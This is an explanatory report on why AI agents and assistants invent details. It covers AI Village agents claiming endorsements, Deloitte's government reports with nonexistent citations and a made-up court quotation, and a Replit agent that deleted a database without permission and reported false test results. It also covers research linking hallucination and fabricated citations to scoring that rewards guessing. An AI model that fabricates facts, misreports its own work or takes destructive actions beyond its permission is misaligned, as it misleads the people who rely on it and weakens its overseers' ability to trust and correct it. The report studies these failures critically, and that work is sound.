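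However, these agents rarely acted on their own, though they had the means to. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even one that had orders to act autonomously. When the researchers told the agents to send greetings to lab members and gave them only names, some failed to find the right address, and a human corrected them in the chat. The Village's agents worked for long stretches without an owner to correct them in this way. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that failures exist, not measure how common they are, so their study can't show how often agents would ask for instructions.

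Agreement between agents supports a claim only if they have separate sources. Kozobarich gives an example from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. Both had relied on the same sign of the sender's identity, which an attacker might have faked, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation. The agents that repeated the Heifer claim likewise all relied on one message from Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 3.7 could correct o3's election result because it looked at the votes.

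More recent Village agents have made some use of outside sources. When they raised money for Doctors Without Borders, they relied on official donation links and public receipts that donors could check, because people might not trust a campaign run by AI. Kozobarich complains that they then put more effort into these checks than into reaching potential donors.

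## Why do commissioned reports cite studies and court rulings that do not exist?

The AI Village's agents sent their false claims directly to charities and journalists. In the following cases, consultants used AI assistants while finishing a report, then delivered it to a government under their firm's name.

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise people on welfare, for example by pausing their payments. Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page Final Report dated 4 July. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the fee was A$440,000.

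Both documents cited works that do not exist, and the Final Report quoted a Federal Court judge saying something that isn't in her ruling. Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and alerted the press. The department published a corrected version on 3 October, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

### How many references were false?

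Reporters gave different numbers because they counted different things, and one invented book can appear in many footnotes. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, mention three nonexistent academic references. They also write that the corrected report drops a dozen references to two works that Lisa Burton Crawford, a Sydney law professor, never wrote. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI* reports ten references to one of the supposed Crawford books. Rudge told the Associated Press that he found up to 20 errors.

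The most detailed count comes from the client, whose staff reviewed the footnotes of both documents and recorded the results in a table. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released the table under freedom-of-information law. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought*, reports that this "quick review" identified 59 potential errors. That matches the number of lines marked "Review required" in the table, 46 for the Final Report and 13 for the Statement of Assurance.

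In nearly half of the 59 lines, staff noted that they couldn't find the source or that it didn't exist. Some of the others concern a misspelt name, an outdated web page or a wrong report number. In the Final Report alone, 23 of about 140 lines, or roughly one in six, have a note that the source is missing or nonexistent, and six of those 23 concern a single nonexistent book.

Staff also missed some errors. They accepted citations that place the same article by the welfare-law scholar Terry Carney in the Monash University Law Review in one document and the UNSW Law Journal Forum in the other, although an article normally appears in only one journal. They accepted a text by Rik van Berkel as both a book chapter and a journal article. They flagged the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in three footnotes but accepted it in two others. The table also has no column for whether a source supports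 the sentence that cites it.

According to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*, only 127 of the 141 sources in the original reference list appear in the corrected version. The other 14 are gone, but Deloitte also added sources, so the new list may have more than 127.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations played down the problem on its web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), describing the update as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". On 3 February 2026 it replaced the corrected report with a third version to make further corrections.

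### Which AI tool was to blame?

Deloitte disclosed in the corrected report that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help assess whether the system's code matched the business requirements and compliance needs. It used the model through a "tool chain" that the department licensed and hosted. Rudge took this as a confession and told Tadros and Karp that "the core analysis was done by an AI". But comparing code with requirements doesn't involve writing footnotes, so the disclosure alone is weak evidence about where the false references came from.

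Better evidence comes from a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, dated 2 September 2025 and also released under freedom-of-information law. In it, Deloitte (2025) explained that its team had used "MyAssist and ChatGPT" at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". MyAssist is the firm's own AI assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Deloitte had investigated and confirmed that using these tools had led to errors in certain footnotes and reference list entries.

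Deloitte delivered the corrected report more than three weeks after this letter. The report disclosed the tool that the department had approved for analysing code. It did not disclose the use of AI on the citations, which Deloitte had already blamed for the errors.

Deloitte had also claimed in the letter that the department knew the cause. In correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), deputy secretary Tania Rishniw replied that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was responsible. Deloitte withdrew the claim on 12 September, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

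It isn't entirely clear which version of ChatGPT the team used. Deloitte's letter calls the approved tool chain "ChatGPT based", so the name could refer to the copy on the department's servers. But HCAMag quotes an internal email that contrasts the restricted tool with ChatGPT, which it describes as "open".

In two of the footnotes, the web link runs on into the name of the website, followed by a plus sign and a number. In one of them this happens three times in a row. This looks like text copied from an answer by ChatGPT's web search, which shows its sources as small labels of that kind. If so, somebody used ChatGPT to format sources and also to find them, which Deloitte didn't mention in its letter.

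An unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that an internal review had linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about AI. The lack of a conclusion about AI is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's letter. Human error is compatible with the letter, since people had to approve what the tools produced, and Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and caught some errors but not all. Its chief executive in Australia, Joanne Gorton, was blunter in an October apology to the department, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

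### How a model completes a citation

According to Deloitte's letter, staff gave the model the draft citations, a style guide and what they called a complete source list, and asked it to complete the citations in that style. In the report's legal style, an article citation needs the author, title, year, volume, journal, first page and usually the exact pages that support the claim.

Suppose a draft footnote contains only "Carney 2024, Journal of Social Security Law 31(1)". The model writes the reference from left to right, so the title comes next after the author's name. If the model finds the title in the source list, it can copy it. If not, it can still write a title that would suit Carney, the journal and the footnoted sentence about automated welfare. The punctuation will be right in either case, and nobody looks up the article as part of the task. The model could leave a gap, but it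 was asked to complete the citation, much as the instructions in Hunter's prompt were not to leave the email blank.

The footnotes Deloitte delivered cite Carney's "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State". The journal, year, volume and issue match a real Carney article, but that article is titled "Automation and conditionality: towards 'virtual' social security?"

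On 22 August, when a journalist first asked about the references, Deloitte drafted a statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". That would mean every false reference had a real source behind it. The same day, Deloitte sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of replacements. The department released the list with its table, so readers can compare the replacements with the original references.

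| False reference | Deloitte's replacement | What the two have in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia’s Welfare State" (2024) | Carney, "Automation and conditionality" (2024) | Author, year, journal, volume and issue |
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021) | A chapter by Crawford and two colleagues in *The Automated State* (2021) | One author, year and publisher |
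| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (2021) | *Interpreting Executive Power* (2020), which Crawford co-edited | One name and the publisher |
| Carolyn Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour" (2012) | Adams, "One office, three champions?" (2014), plus an article by two other scholars | The author |

Deloitte's explanation works well for Carney but is less convincing for the Crawford books. The Final Report cites the first of these books in six footnotes, each with its own page range, such as 47–9 or 122–5. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same chapter and gave no page numbers. Someone who had worked from the chapter would probably have known which pages to cite.

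The explanation doesn't fit the Adams citation. Her real article is about the office of Australia's Information Commissioner, and Deloitte introduced it with "Cf", which lawyers use to mean "compare" when a source doesn't directly support the point. Deloitte may have had no source for that sentence, in which case completing the citation meant inventing evidence. The false reference may also have been in the draft already, perhaps from an earlier use of AI. This can't be ruled out because Deloitte hasn't published the drafts or the source list.

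### Why the authors are real

False references often name real academics, such as Carney, Crawford and Adams. A scholar's name appears in many texts about their subject, including other people's footnotes, but the exact title of any one article appears in far fewer. A language model can therefore associate Carney with automated welfare in Australia without being able to reproduce the titles of his articles. It is then likely to make up a title that fits the topic.

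Real names also make a false reference harder to spot. Someone who searches for Crawford will find a law professor at a well-known university. Rudge knew her work, and the cited title struck him as preposterous. He told the Associated Press that his colleagues' work had been used as "tokens of legitimacy" and cited without being read.

Models can also merge two people into one. Three footnotes in the Final Report cite a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" at a forum of the Australian Institute of Administrative Law in September 2014. Department staff found a Justice Perry and a separate Dr Natalie Cujes, and noted that the institute's forum took place in July and November that year, not September. The footnotes may be based on a real speech or paper, but the event they describe seems never to have happened.

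The department looked at the footnotes before accepting the report. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, most of them broken links. The references to the Crawford books had no links, so anyone checking only the links would have missed them.

### The judge's words

The invented quotation concerns robo-debt, a scheme in which the Australian government calculated welfare debts automatically. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. On 27 November 2019 Justice Jennifer Davies issued consent orders, which record an outcome both sides have accepted.

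The Final Report quotes "Justice Davis" as holding that the decision-maker must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed, and that nobody may reduce a person's entitlements on an unsupported assumption. It cites paragraphs 25 and 26. A journalist pointed out to the department that the court orders contain neither the quotation nor any paragraphs with those numbers. Another quotation, supposedly from paragraph 30, came from paragraph 9. The case number the report gave belonged to an unrelated migration case.

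This is probably connected with the other task in Deloitte's letter, in which staff asked the model to shorten their own summary of the Amato case. A model that works from a summary doesn't have the ruling's wording. If the summary paraphrased the legal position, the model could have turned the paraphrase into a direct quotation and added paragraph numbers, because legal quotations normally have them.

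However, the quotation may already have been in the prepared summary, which Deloitte hasn't published. The letter attributes the false citations to AI but doesn't mention the quotation. Deloitte later told the department only that its summary of the case "contained errors" and that it had revised the summary. Whether a person or AI wrote the quotation, the missing input was the text of the orders, which staff could have pasted into the prompt.

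Rudge considered this worse than the false books, because the report in effect audited whether the department was complying with the law. An official may rely on what a report presents as a judge's statement of the law, while a reader loses little by skipping a footnote to an academic book.

### Invented studies in a Canadian health plan

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published its Health Human Resources Plan, a 526-page document by Deloitte about recruiting and keeping health workers. It cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. In November, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, an article in the local news outlet The Independent, identified at least four citations in the plan to papers that do not, or appear not to, exist.

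| Claim in the plan | Title of the cited study | What the news outlet learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentives for existing staff cost less than recruiting and training new people | "The cost-effectiveness of a rural retention program for registered nurses in Canada" | Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author, said her team never did such an analysis and never had the financial data for it |
| Local recruitment is typically the most cost-effective strategy | "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada" | Gail Tomblin Murphy, a supposed co-author, said the paper doesn't exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other authors |
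| Respiratory therapists in acute care reported more work and stress because of the pandemic | "The impact of COVID-19 on respiratory therapist workload and stress levels in Canada" | The link leads to an article on another subject in the same journal, and searches didn't find the paper |

The titles of the nonexistent studies closely match the claims they are cited to support. We'd expect this if someone had written the claim first and then asked an AI assistant for a study to back it up. Researchers title real studies without knowing which sentences will later cite them, so the match is usually looser.

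Deloitte Canada's statement fits this order of events. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes the firm as saying that AI had not written the report and had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". If that is accurate, the consultants made the claims about cost, and AI supplied some of the studies that seemed to prove them.

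These references are more misleading than the one to Carney, which gave a real article a false title. The first two imply that researchers had measured the savings from keeping nurses or hiring locally. MacLeod's team made no such measurement, so reformatting that footnote could not have corrected it. The claim about respiratory therapists is less controversial, and an ordinary literature search might have found a real study to support it.

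Less is public about how this happened than in the Australian case, because there is no letter describing the prompts. An independent inquiry might have described them. The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report* says the province's accounting regulator decided to investigate after a resident complained. But FIPA's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, from 2026, reports that the regulator will not investigate.

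The problem isn't confined to one firm, although Deloitte's two reports are the best documented. CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use* notes that the health plan was the second major report in the province found to contain false citations. Two months earlier, journalists had exposed false sources in the first, the Education Accord, a plan for the province's education system.

### Do the findings still stand?

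Deloitte maintains that its findings stand in both countries. In Australia, it told the department that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the substance was unchanged.

Much of the Australian review is plausibly unaffected by its false citations. Many of its footnotes cite legislation, government statistics, interviews and internal documents. Its main findings, such as poor documentation and defects in the software, concern the department's own system and would not have needed a law professor's book to support them, so removing the nonexistent one does not weaken them.

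Rudge told reporters that Deloitte's corrected version had replaced single false references with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. Other academics called the new citations irrelevant, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI Scandal* (2025).

The Carney footnote shows why the choice of source can matter. Deloitte cited him to support a recommendation about how to develop the department's software. The journalist who queried the reference noted that the real article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning overly rigid conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and that flexible software would allow more human assessment. Deloitte may be right, but it has to support that argument itself, because Carney's article doesn't make it.

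Rudge goes further and says the recommendations can't be trusted, because AI did the core analysis. The false references aren't evidence of that, since they came from a separate task at the end of the project. Deloitte says its staff also reviewed GPT-4o's comparison of the code with the requirements, but it has published no test of that comparison's accuracy.

The defence is weaker for the Canadian plan. Two of its invented studies were about the cost of keeping or recruiting health workers, and the province had paid for advice on that subject. If Deloitte had other evidence that local recruitment is cheaper, it could have cited it, and if it had none, the claim was only the consultants' opinion.

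## Why did the agents invent instead of asking?

The cases differ in what the agent or assistant was missing, and in whether anybody was there to ask about it.

| What was missing | Cases | Who could have answered a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A value that nobody had supplied | The shop's payment account, Kyle Law's past | Andon Labs, Evan Ratliff |
| A value that the system failed to find or never looked up | The charities' email addresses, the colleague in the simulated company, Deloitte's source titles | The charities themselves, the other simulated colleagues, the consultants |
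| Data that had disappeared or that nobody had entered | The contacts in SaaStr's app | Jason Lemkin |
| Something that did not exist | Heifer's endorsement, the puzzle game's players, the studies in the Canadian health plan | Nobody could have supplied it, but somebody could have confirmed that there was none |
| A value forgotten between sessions | o3's placeholders, perhaps the shop's payment account | The AI Village's organisers, Andon Labs |

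The payment account appears twice because Anthropic hasn't said whether Claudius ever had it.

In most of these cases, somebody could have answered the agent's questions. Claudius could put questions to Andon Labs for free, Lemkin spent most of his days talking to the Replit agent, and Deloitte's consultants were reading the model's output. Having nobody to ask is therefore a weak explanation. It fits the AI Village best, because its agents went for long stretches without an owner, but even there people sometimes joined the chat.

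Asking can stall a task until somebody replies. One of Andon Labs' later agents waited half an hour for staff to process refunds. Some agents ask anyway, including those that Shapira and colleagues studied.

### A field that needs a value

Agents may also invent details because the tool or format requires a value, such as an email's recipient or an article's title. The best test of this explanation concerns citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open-weight models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Each model got each question in several wordings, so only the request changed.

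Models with the usual assistant training fabricated citations in 39.5 per cent of their answers when the prompt was neutrally worded, and in 68.9 per cent when it asked for citations. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, they fabricated them in 47.1 per cent, so length accounts for only part of the rise.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Another language model searched the web to check whether each citation existed, and one person reviewed a sample of the results. Naboulsi later corrected for a fault in this process. The estimated difference between asking for citations and asking for length is 28 points with the correction and 13 without it.

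Deloitte's staff made a similar request when they asked a model to complete citations. Naboulsi's result makes it more plausible that the request itself caused some of the false references, although Deloitte's model had a source list, unlike Naboulsi's models.

In other cases, agents invented details with no required field to fill. Claudius named the payment account in a Slack message, where it could have written that it would check. Kyle Law made up a degree during a phone call. Even when a field is required, an agent can ask before it uses the tool.

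### Instructions that rule out a gap

Hunter's third prompt included an instruction not to leave the email blank, and the models almost stopped refusing. But few of the documented cases involved such an instruction. Claudius's prompt invited questions, and the published parts of Lemkin's instructions were prohibitions.

Allowing a model to leave a gap doesn't always stop it from inventing an answer either. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt was "If you know, just respond with DD-MM", and in three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a model answering even though it was asked to answer only if it knew. However, the prompt also prescribes a format that doesn't allow for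 "I don't know".

A clearer instruction can work much better. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes tests in which models had to decline questions when they had no evidence for an answer. A reply that began with "ABSTAIN" counted as declining, so models had a set way to report missing evidence. Without special instructions, at least one model answered all 100 questions in a set that came with no evidence. With an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have declined.

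These models are old. A model that declined everything would also have got a perfect score on the 100 questions, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model can tell which questions to decline. An agent has to make that judgment during a task, when no researcher has sorted the questions for it.

### A guess scores better than a blank

Kalai and colleagues give the most developed explanation of why a model would answer when it lacks the information, and their explanation concerns two stages of training.

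In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. With enough text it learns to spell, because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday this way because birthdays follow no pattern. If the model has learned that biographies contain birth dates but has never seen this person's, it can only guess a day of the year, and it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

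Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks. One is to write true statements. The other is to sort statements into true and false, where half of the statements are true and the other half are random errors. They prove that, for a model fresh from pretraining, the two error rates are linked roughly as follows:

(rate of errors in writing) ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in sorting)

When a model can't tell true statements from false ones, as with birthdays it doesn't know, it will also make errors when it writes them. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the rule of thumb that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The username of an office shop's payment account presumably never appeared in Claude's training text.

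Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know. According to Kalai and colleagues, this only partly happens, because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The guessed email address of Maria Lopez, the charity's head of programmes, had a 36 per cent chance of being right, so a guess like it would earn an average of 0.36 points on such a test, compared with zero for a blank.

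| Scoring rule | Expected score for the guess | Score for a blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point if right, 0 if wrong | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 point if right, −1 if wrong | 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 | 0 |
| 1 point if right, −3 if wrong | 0.36 − 1.92 = −1.56 | 0 |

Under the first rule, guessing scores better on average than leaving a blank, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, guessing scores better only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of one point and 75 per cent for a penalty of three.

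OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and left 1 per cent unanswered. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore scored slightly higher on accuracy, the usual measure, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers.

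Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in the revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), that the usual scoring also gives no credit for asking for clarification. A model that developers selected using such tests therefore never gained anything in them by asking.

The Nature article also reports an experiment in which four leading models answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, once normally and once with a safeguard. With the safeguard, each model wrote two answers, compared them and declined to answer if they disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 per cent to 9 per cent, but it also cut its right answers from 71 per cent to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the safeguard.

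### Replies to the argument

The experiment shows that the scoring favours guessing, but not that this causes models to guess. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers, described the 2025 work in a talk as "entirely theoretical" (Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

Experiments that change the reward provide more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports training runs that gave models some credit for saying "I don't know". Adjusting that credit shifted the balance between right and wrong answers, and a moderate amount reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

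Naboulsi's results fit the theory less well. Most of the increase in made-up citations happened while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before the last stages of training, which favour the answers that evaluators prefer. If rewards were the main cause, most of the increase should have come in those last stages. Part of the increase is trivial, since the untrained models hardly cited anything. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest for real but obscure sources, where a model should be more likely to invent a citation, but the results didn't show this.

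Another of Naboulsi's experiments supports the idea that careless evaluation could reward invention. A simple program that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number of citations, gave the trained model's answer the higher score in 86 per cent of pairs. But Naboulsi did not change the reward during training, and his verdict on the idea is "possibly, but not proven", because models may just be following the instruction to provide citations.

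Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive theory altogether. They argue that a language model has to produce some continuation and has nothing inside it that registers whether the continuation is true, so no scoring rule can remove the cause. They say only an outside check can, and cite their own earlier work, in which a program prevented all false answers by comparing each answer with a database and blocking unsupported ones.

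That result shows that an outside check can work, but it doesn't show that everything else fails. Models can also learn when to write "I don't know", which is a continuation like any other. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that the model would only be copying a pattern of abstaining, without any access to the truth. But that would have been enough for Claudius's customers if the model abstained in the right places.

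Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal activity can be used to detect made-up citations. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Tülu 3 8B, while it wrote citations. Given one real and one made-up citation, the classifier ranked them correctly about 89 per cent of the time. Naboulsi warns that this doesn't mean the model knows which citations are fake.

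The incentive theory fits the report's guessed email addresses well, because they had a fair chance of being right. It fits the false references less well. Publications usually appear many times in the training text, so the rule about facts that appear only once doesn't predict many errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not come from guessing, because a model can also repeat a common misconception, so the error alone doesn't identify its cause.

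None of this research looked at agents in a job where they could have asked someone. It seems plausible that a habit formed in tests would carry over to a shop or an office, but nobody has traced any of the documented cases to how developers trained the model.

### Goals that reward a good story

Scoring can explain why a model fills a gap, but the AI Village's agents also invented endorsements that their emails didn't need, because they were trying to persuade. The same goes for the investment Kyle Law claimed in his pitch and the newspaper coverage Gaskell implied to sponsors.

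Most of the false claims that Tekofsky collected favoured the agent that made them, and some were about the agent's own work. Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent promotional emails for its online store and set up pages for the store on Instagram and Google. A fan of the project wrote to tell the agent that none of this had happened. The o3 agent insisted that it owned Opus's account on the survey service Typeform.

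A persuasive goal may even have affected how Sonnet 4.5 read Heifer's refusal, because the misreading already appears in its private reasoning. Showing the same model the same reply without giving it anything to promote could test this, but Tekofsky doesn't report such a test.

This explanation fails for the payment account, because Claudius gained nothing by inventing it. A tendency to please customers fits better. Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made Claudius far too willing to agree to requests, such as those for discounts. When a customer asks where to pay, giving an account name looks more helpful than saying "I'll find out". Anthropic doesn't apply its explanation to the payment account, though, and the logs that might support doing so are unpublished.

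### Long sessions

The way agents keep notes over long sessions explains well how o3's placeholders and Kyle's biography came to be treated as facts. The length of the campaign may also explain why the emails about the puzzle game gradually drifted.

The length of a session helps explain why inventions lasted and spread, but it is a weaker explanation of how they began. Sonnet 4.5 made things up from its first emails about the game, DeepSeek-V3 invented Kalai's birthdays in reply to a single question, and Kyle made up his degree when his memory document was almost empty. Better labels in the notes would therefore help limit the spread of inventions but not prevent them.

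### Did the agents lie?

Lemkin told his followers that the Replit agent "lied on purpose", according to Cybernews. His charge covered the agent's fake people, fake reports and false test results, as well as its claim that nobody could recover the deleted data. Replit called that last claim a "hallucination", according to SFist.

Lying means saying something the speaker believes is false so that someone else will believe it. Nobody can inspect a model's beliefs or be sure it has any, but a log can show whether the model had the correct information in its context. That is a better way to separate the cases than the word "lie".

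The claim about recovery fits Replit's description, because the agent had no backup documents, but the false test results don't fit it. If the agent typed those results into the program itself, as it said it had, then its own recent work contained the evidence that they were made up. Lemkin's argument is stronger on the test results, although an outsider can't be certain without the log.

Among the published cases, the small OpenAI model at Andon Labs came closest to lying, because it sent invented names for the pricing team just after reminding itself not to fabricate any. But its reasoning contains no plan to mislead, and it may have treated the names as placeholders.

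Tekofsky studied the AI Village, where 16 models had run for dozens to hundreds of hours each, and found no case of an agent stating an intention to lie in its chain of thought and then lying. She adds that experiments elsewhere have caught models doing this, though rarely. She doesn't call the Village's false claims lies, but she says people would object to such convenient falsehoods from a human colleague, whether or not they were intentional.

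The lack of any plan to deceive in the agents' recorded reasoning is only moderate evidence that they had no such intent, because a chain of thought can be incomplete. It does count against the strongest reading of Lemkin's charge, that an agent decides to deceive its user and hides the decision. If agents did this often, at least one such decision would probably appear in so many hours of recorded reasoning.

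The agent's intent makes little difference to the person who relied on the false detail, but whether the agent had the facts matters for preventing the next one. Backup documents would probably have prevented the claim about recovery. More information would not have helped Opus 4.1, which already had Heifer's refusal in its notes.

### What is "I panicked" worth?

Lemkin's evidence for intent was the agent's own confession. The agent also supplied the best-known explanation for the deletion: Fortune reports that, when questioned, it admitted it had "panicked".

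The agent had first explained the empty database differently. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes an earlier message in which the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". The two accounts can't both be complete, since the agent didn't mention any command of its own in the earlier one and mentioned panic only in the later one.

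Lemkin's questions probably influenced the agent's answers. Tom's Hardware quotes one that began "So you deleted our entire database without permission". That question already contains most of the confession, and a model that tends to agree with its user will supply the rest. Some days earlier, Lemkin had also asked the agent to write an apology email, and he complained that the email itself contained lies or half-truths.

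A model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by continuing the text in its context. That text includes the commands it ran and the user's angry messages, but no record of why it chose those commands. People who have made a sudden, disastrous mistake often say they panicked, so the model is likely to use that word whatever happened inside it.

Human explanations have a similar weakness. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares language models with the people in a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who gave plausible reasons for their choices even though those reasons had not determined what they chose. The comparison is conceptual and doesn't test any model.

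*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify a teenager's answer, then recorded how they explained their judgments after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, often about its own reasoning. Yet in the blind sessions, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. The researchers conclude that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as reports of how the models reached their judgments. That conclusion rests largely on one model and a word count, so it supports caution about such explanations but doesn't establish a general rule.

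The agents in the documented cases also admitted mistakes and then repeated them. After calling itself "lazy and deceptive", the Replit agent apologised for doing what Lemkin had explicitly told it not to do, Gizmodo reports. A day later, Lemkin complained about fake data again. When an employee pointed out to Claudius that almost all of its customers qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount, it called this an excellent point and said it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

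An agent's confession can still help establish what it did. The Replit agent named the command it had run, which Replit could check against its logs, but nobody can check its claim of panic that way. A better way to find the cause would be to rerun the situation many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the wording of the request or whether the real data is there, as Naboulsi and Hunter did with their prompts. For the Replit case, this would require the full conversation, which is unpublished.

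## How often does this happen, and do newer models do it less?

The reported cases can't show how often agents invent details, because they include only the inventions that people noticed, and nobody counts the tasks that went well. They are also a poor guide to current models, because most involve models from 2024 and 2025, such as the GPT-4o behind Deloitte's AI assistant and the Claude Sonnet 3.7 that ran Anthropic's shop. Their developers have since released several newer generations.

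To measure a rate, testers have to withhold an input and count how often the model makes it up. Hunter's email test and Naboulsi's citation test produced rates, but neither was designed to compare a model with its successors. Developers make that comparison when they release a model, and publish the results in its system card, a document that reports the model's tests and known faults.

### Asking about things that aren't there

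OpenAI tested GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, on questions about charts with the charts removed. GPT-5 gave confident answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 87 per cent for the older o3, the model that turned placeholders into facts in the AI Village. That is a large improvement in handling one kind of missing information, but GPT-5 still invented things elsewhere. The agent that described a nonexistent cart-filling script to Andon Labs, in a report from the same month, ran on GPT-5.

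Anthropic has published the more detailed series of tests. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two sets of 500 prompts. The first set asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tool for doing so. To answer truthfully, the model has to say that the tool is missing. The second set refers to something that isn't there, such as a missing attachment, an earlier conversation that never took place or an unfilled slot in a template, and the model should ask for the missing piece.

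A tool's result reaches a model as text, so a model without the tool can write a result itself. Earlier Claude models often wrote both the request to the tool and a made-up reply. Mythos Preview consistently stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run.

The table shows the share of answers that invented nothing. The figures up to Mythos Preview come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's charts, and those for Opus 4.7 come from the article *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). For Opus 4.8, the table instead gives the ranking from Anthropic's *System Card* for that model (May 2026).

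| Model | Tool missing | Attachment, conversation or other reference missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% | 80.8% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% | 80.8% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | 80.8% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.8% or less | 80.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Highest of the models compared | Slightly below Opus 4.7 |

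The jump from 26 per cent for Opus 4.6 to about 85 per cent for Mythos Preview is misleading, because Anthropic built the missing-tool set from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated. (In April it attached this warning to both sets, in May only to this one.)

Suppose that models A and B each invent something on 100 out of 1,000 prompts, but that their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts on which A failed, B will fail on about 10 of them. B then scores 90 per cent and A scores close to zero, although the two are equally reliable. A would do somewhat better when tested again, because a model's answers vary between attempts, and this is presumably how Opus 4.6 reached 26 per cent. The same selection may have lowered Opus 4.5's score, since closely related models are likely to fail on similar prompts.

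The fairest comparison is therefore between Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Across these three, results improved a little for missing tools but not for missing references. Mythos Preview's two-point lead over Opus 4.7 is 10 prompts out of 500, and Anthropic notes that the confidence intervals in its May comparison overlap. None of the percentages is a rate for ordinary use, because Anthropic wanted the missing-tool prompts to be difficult.

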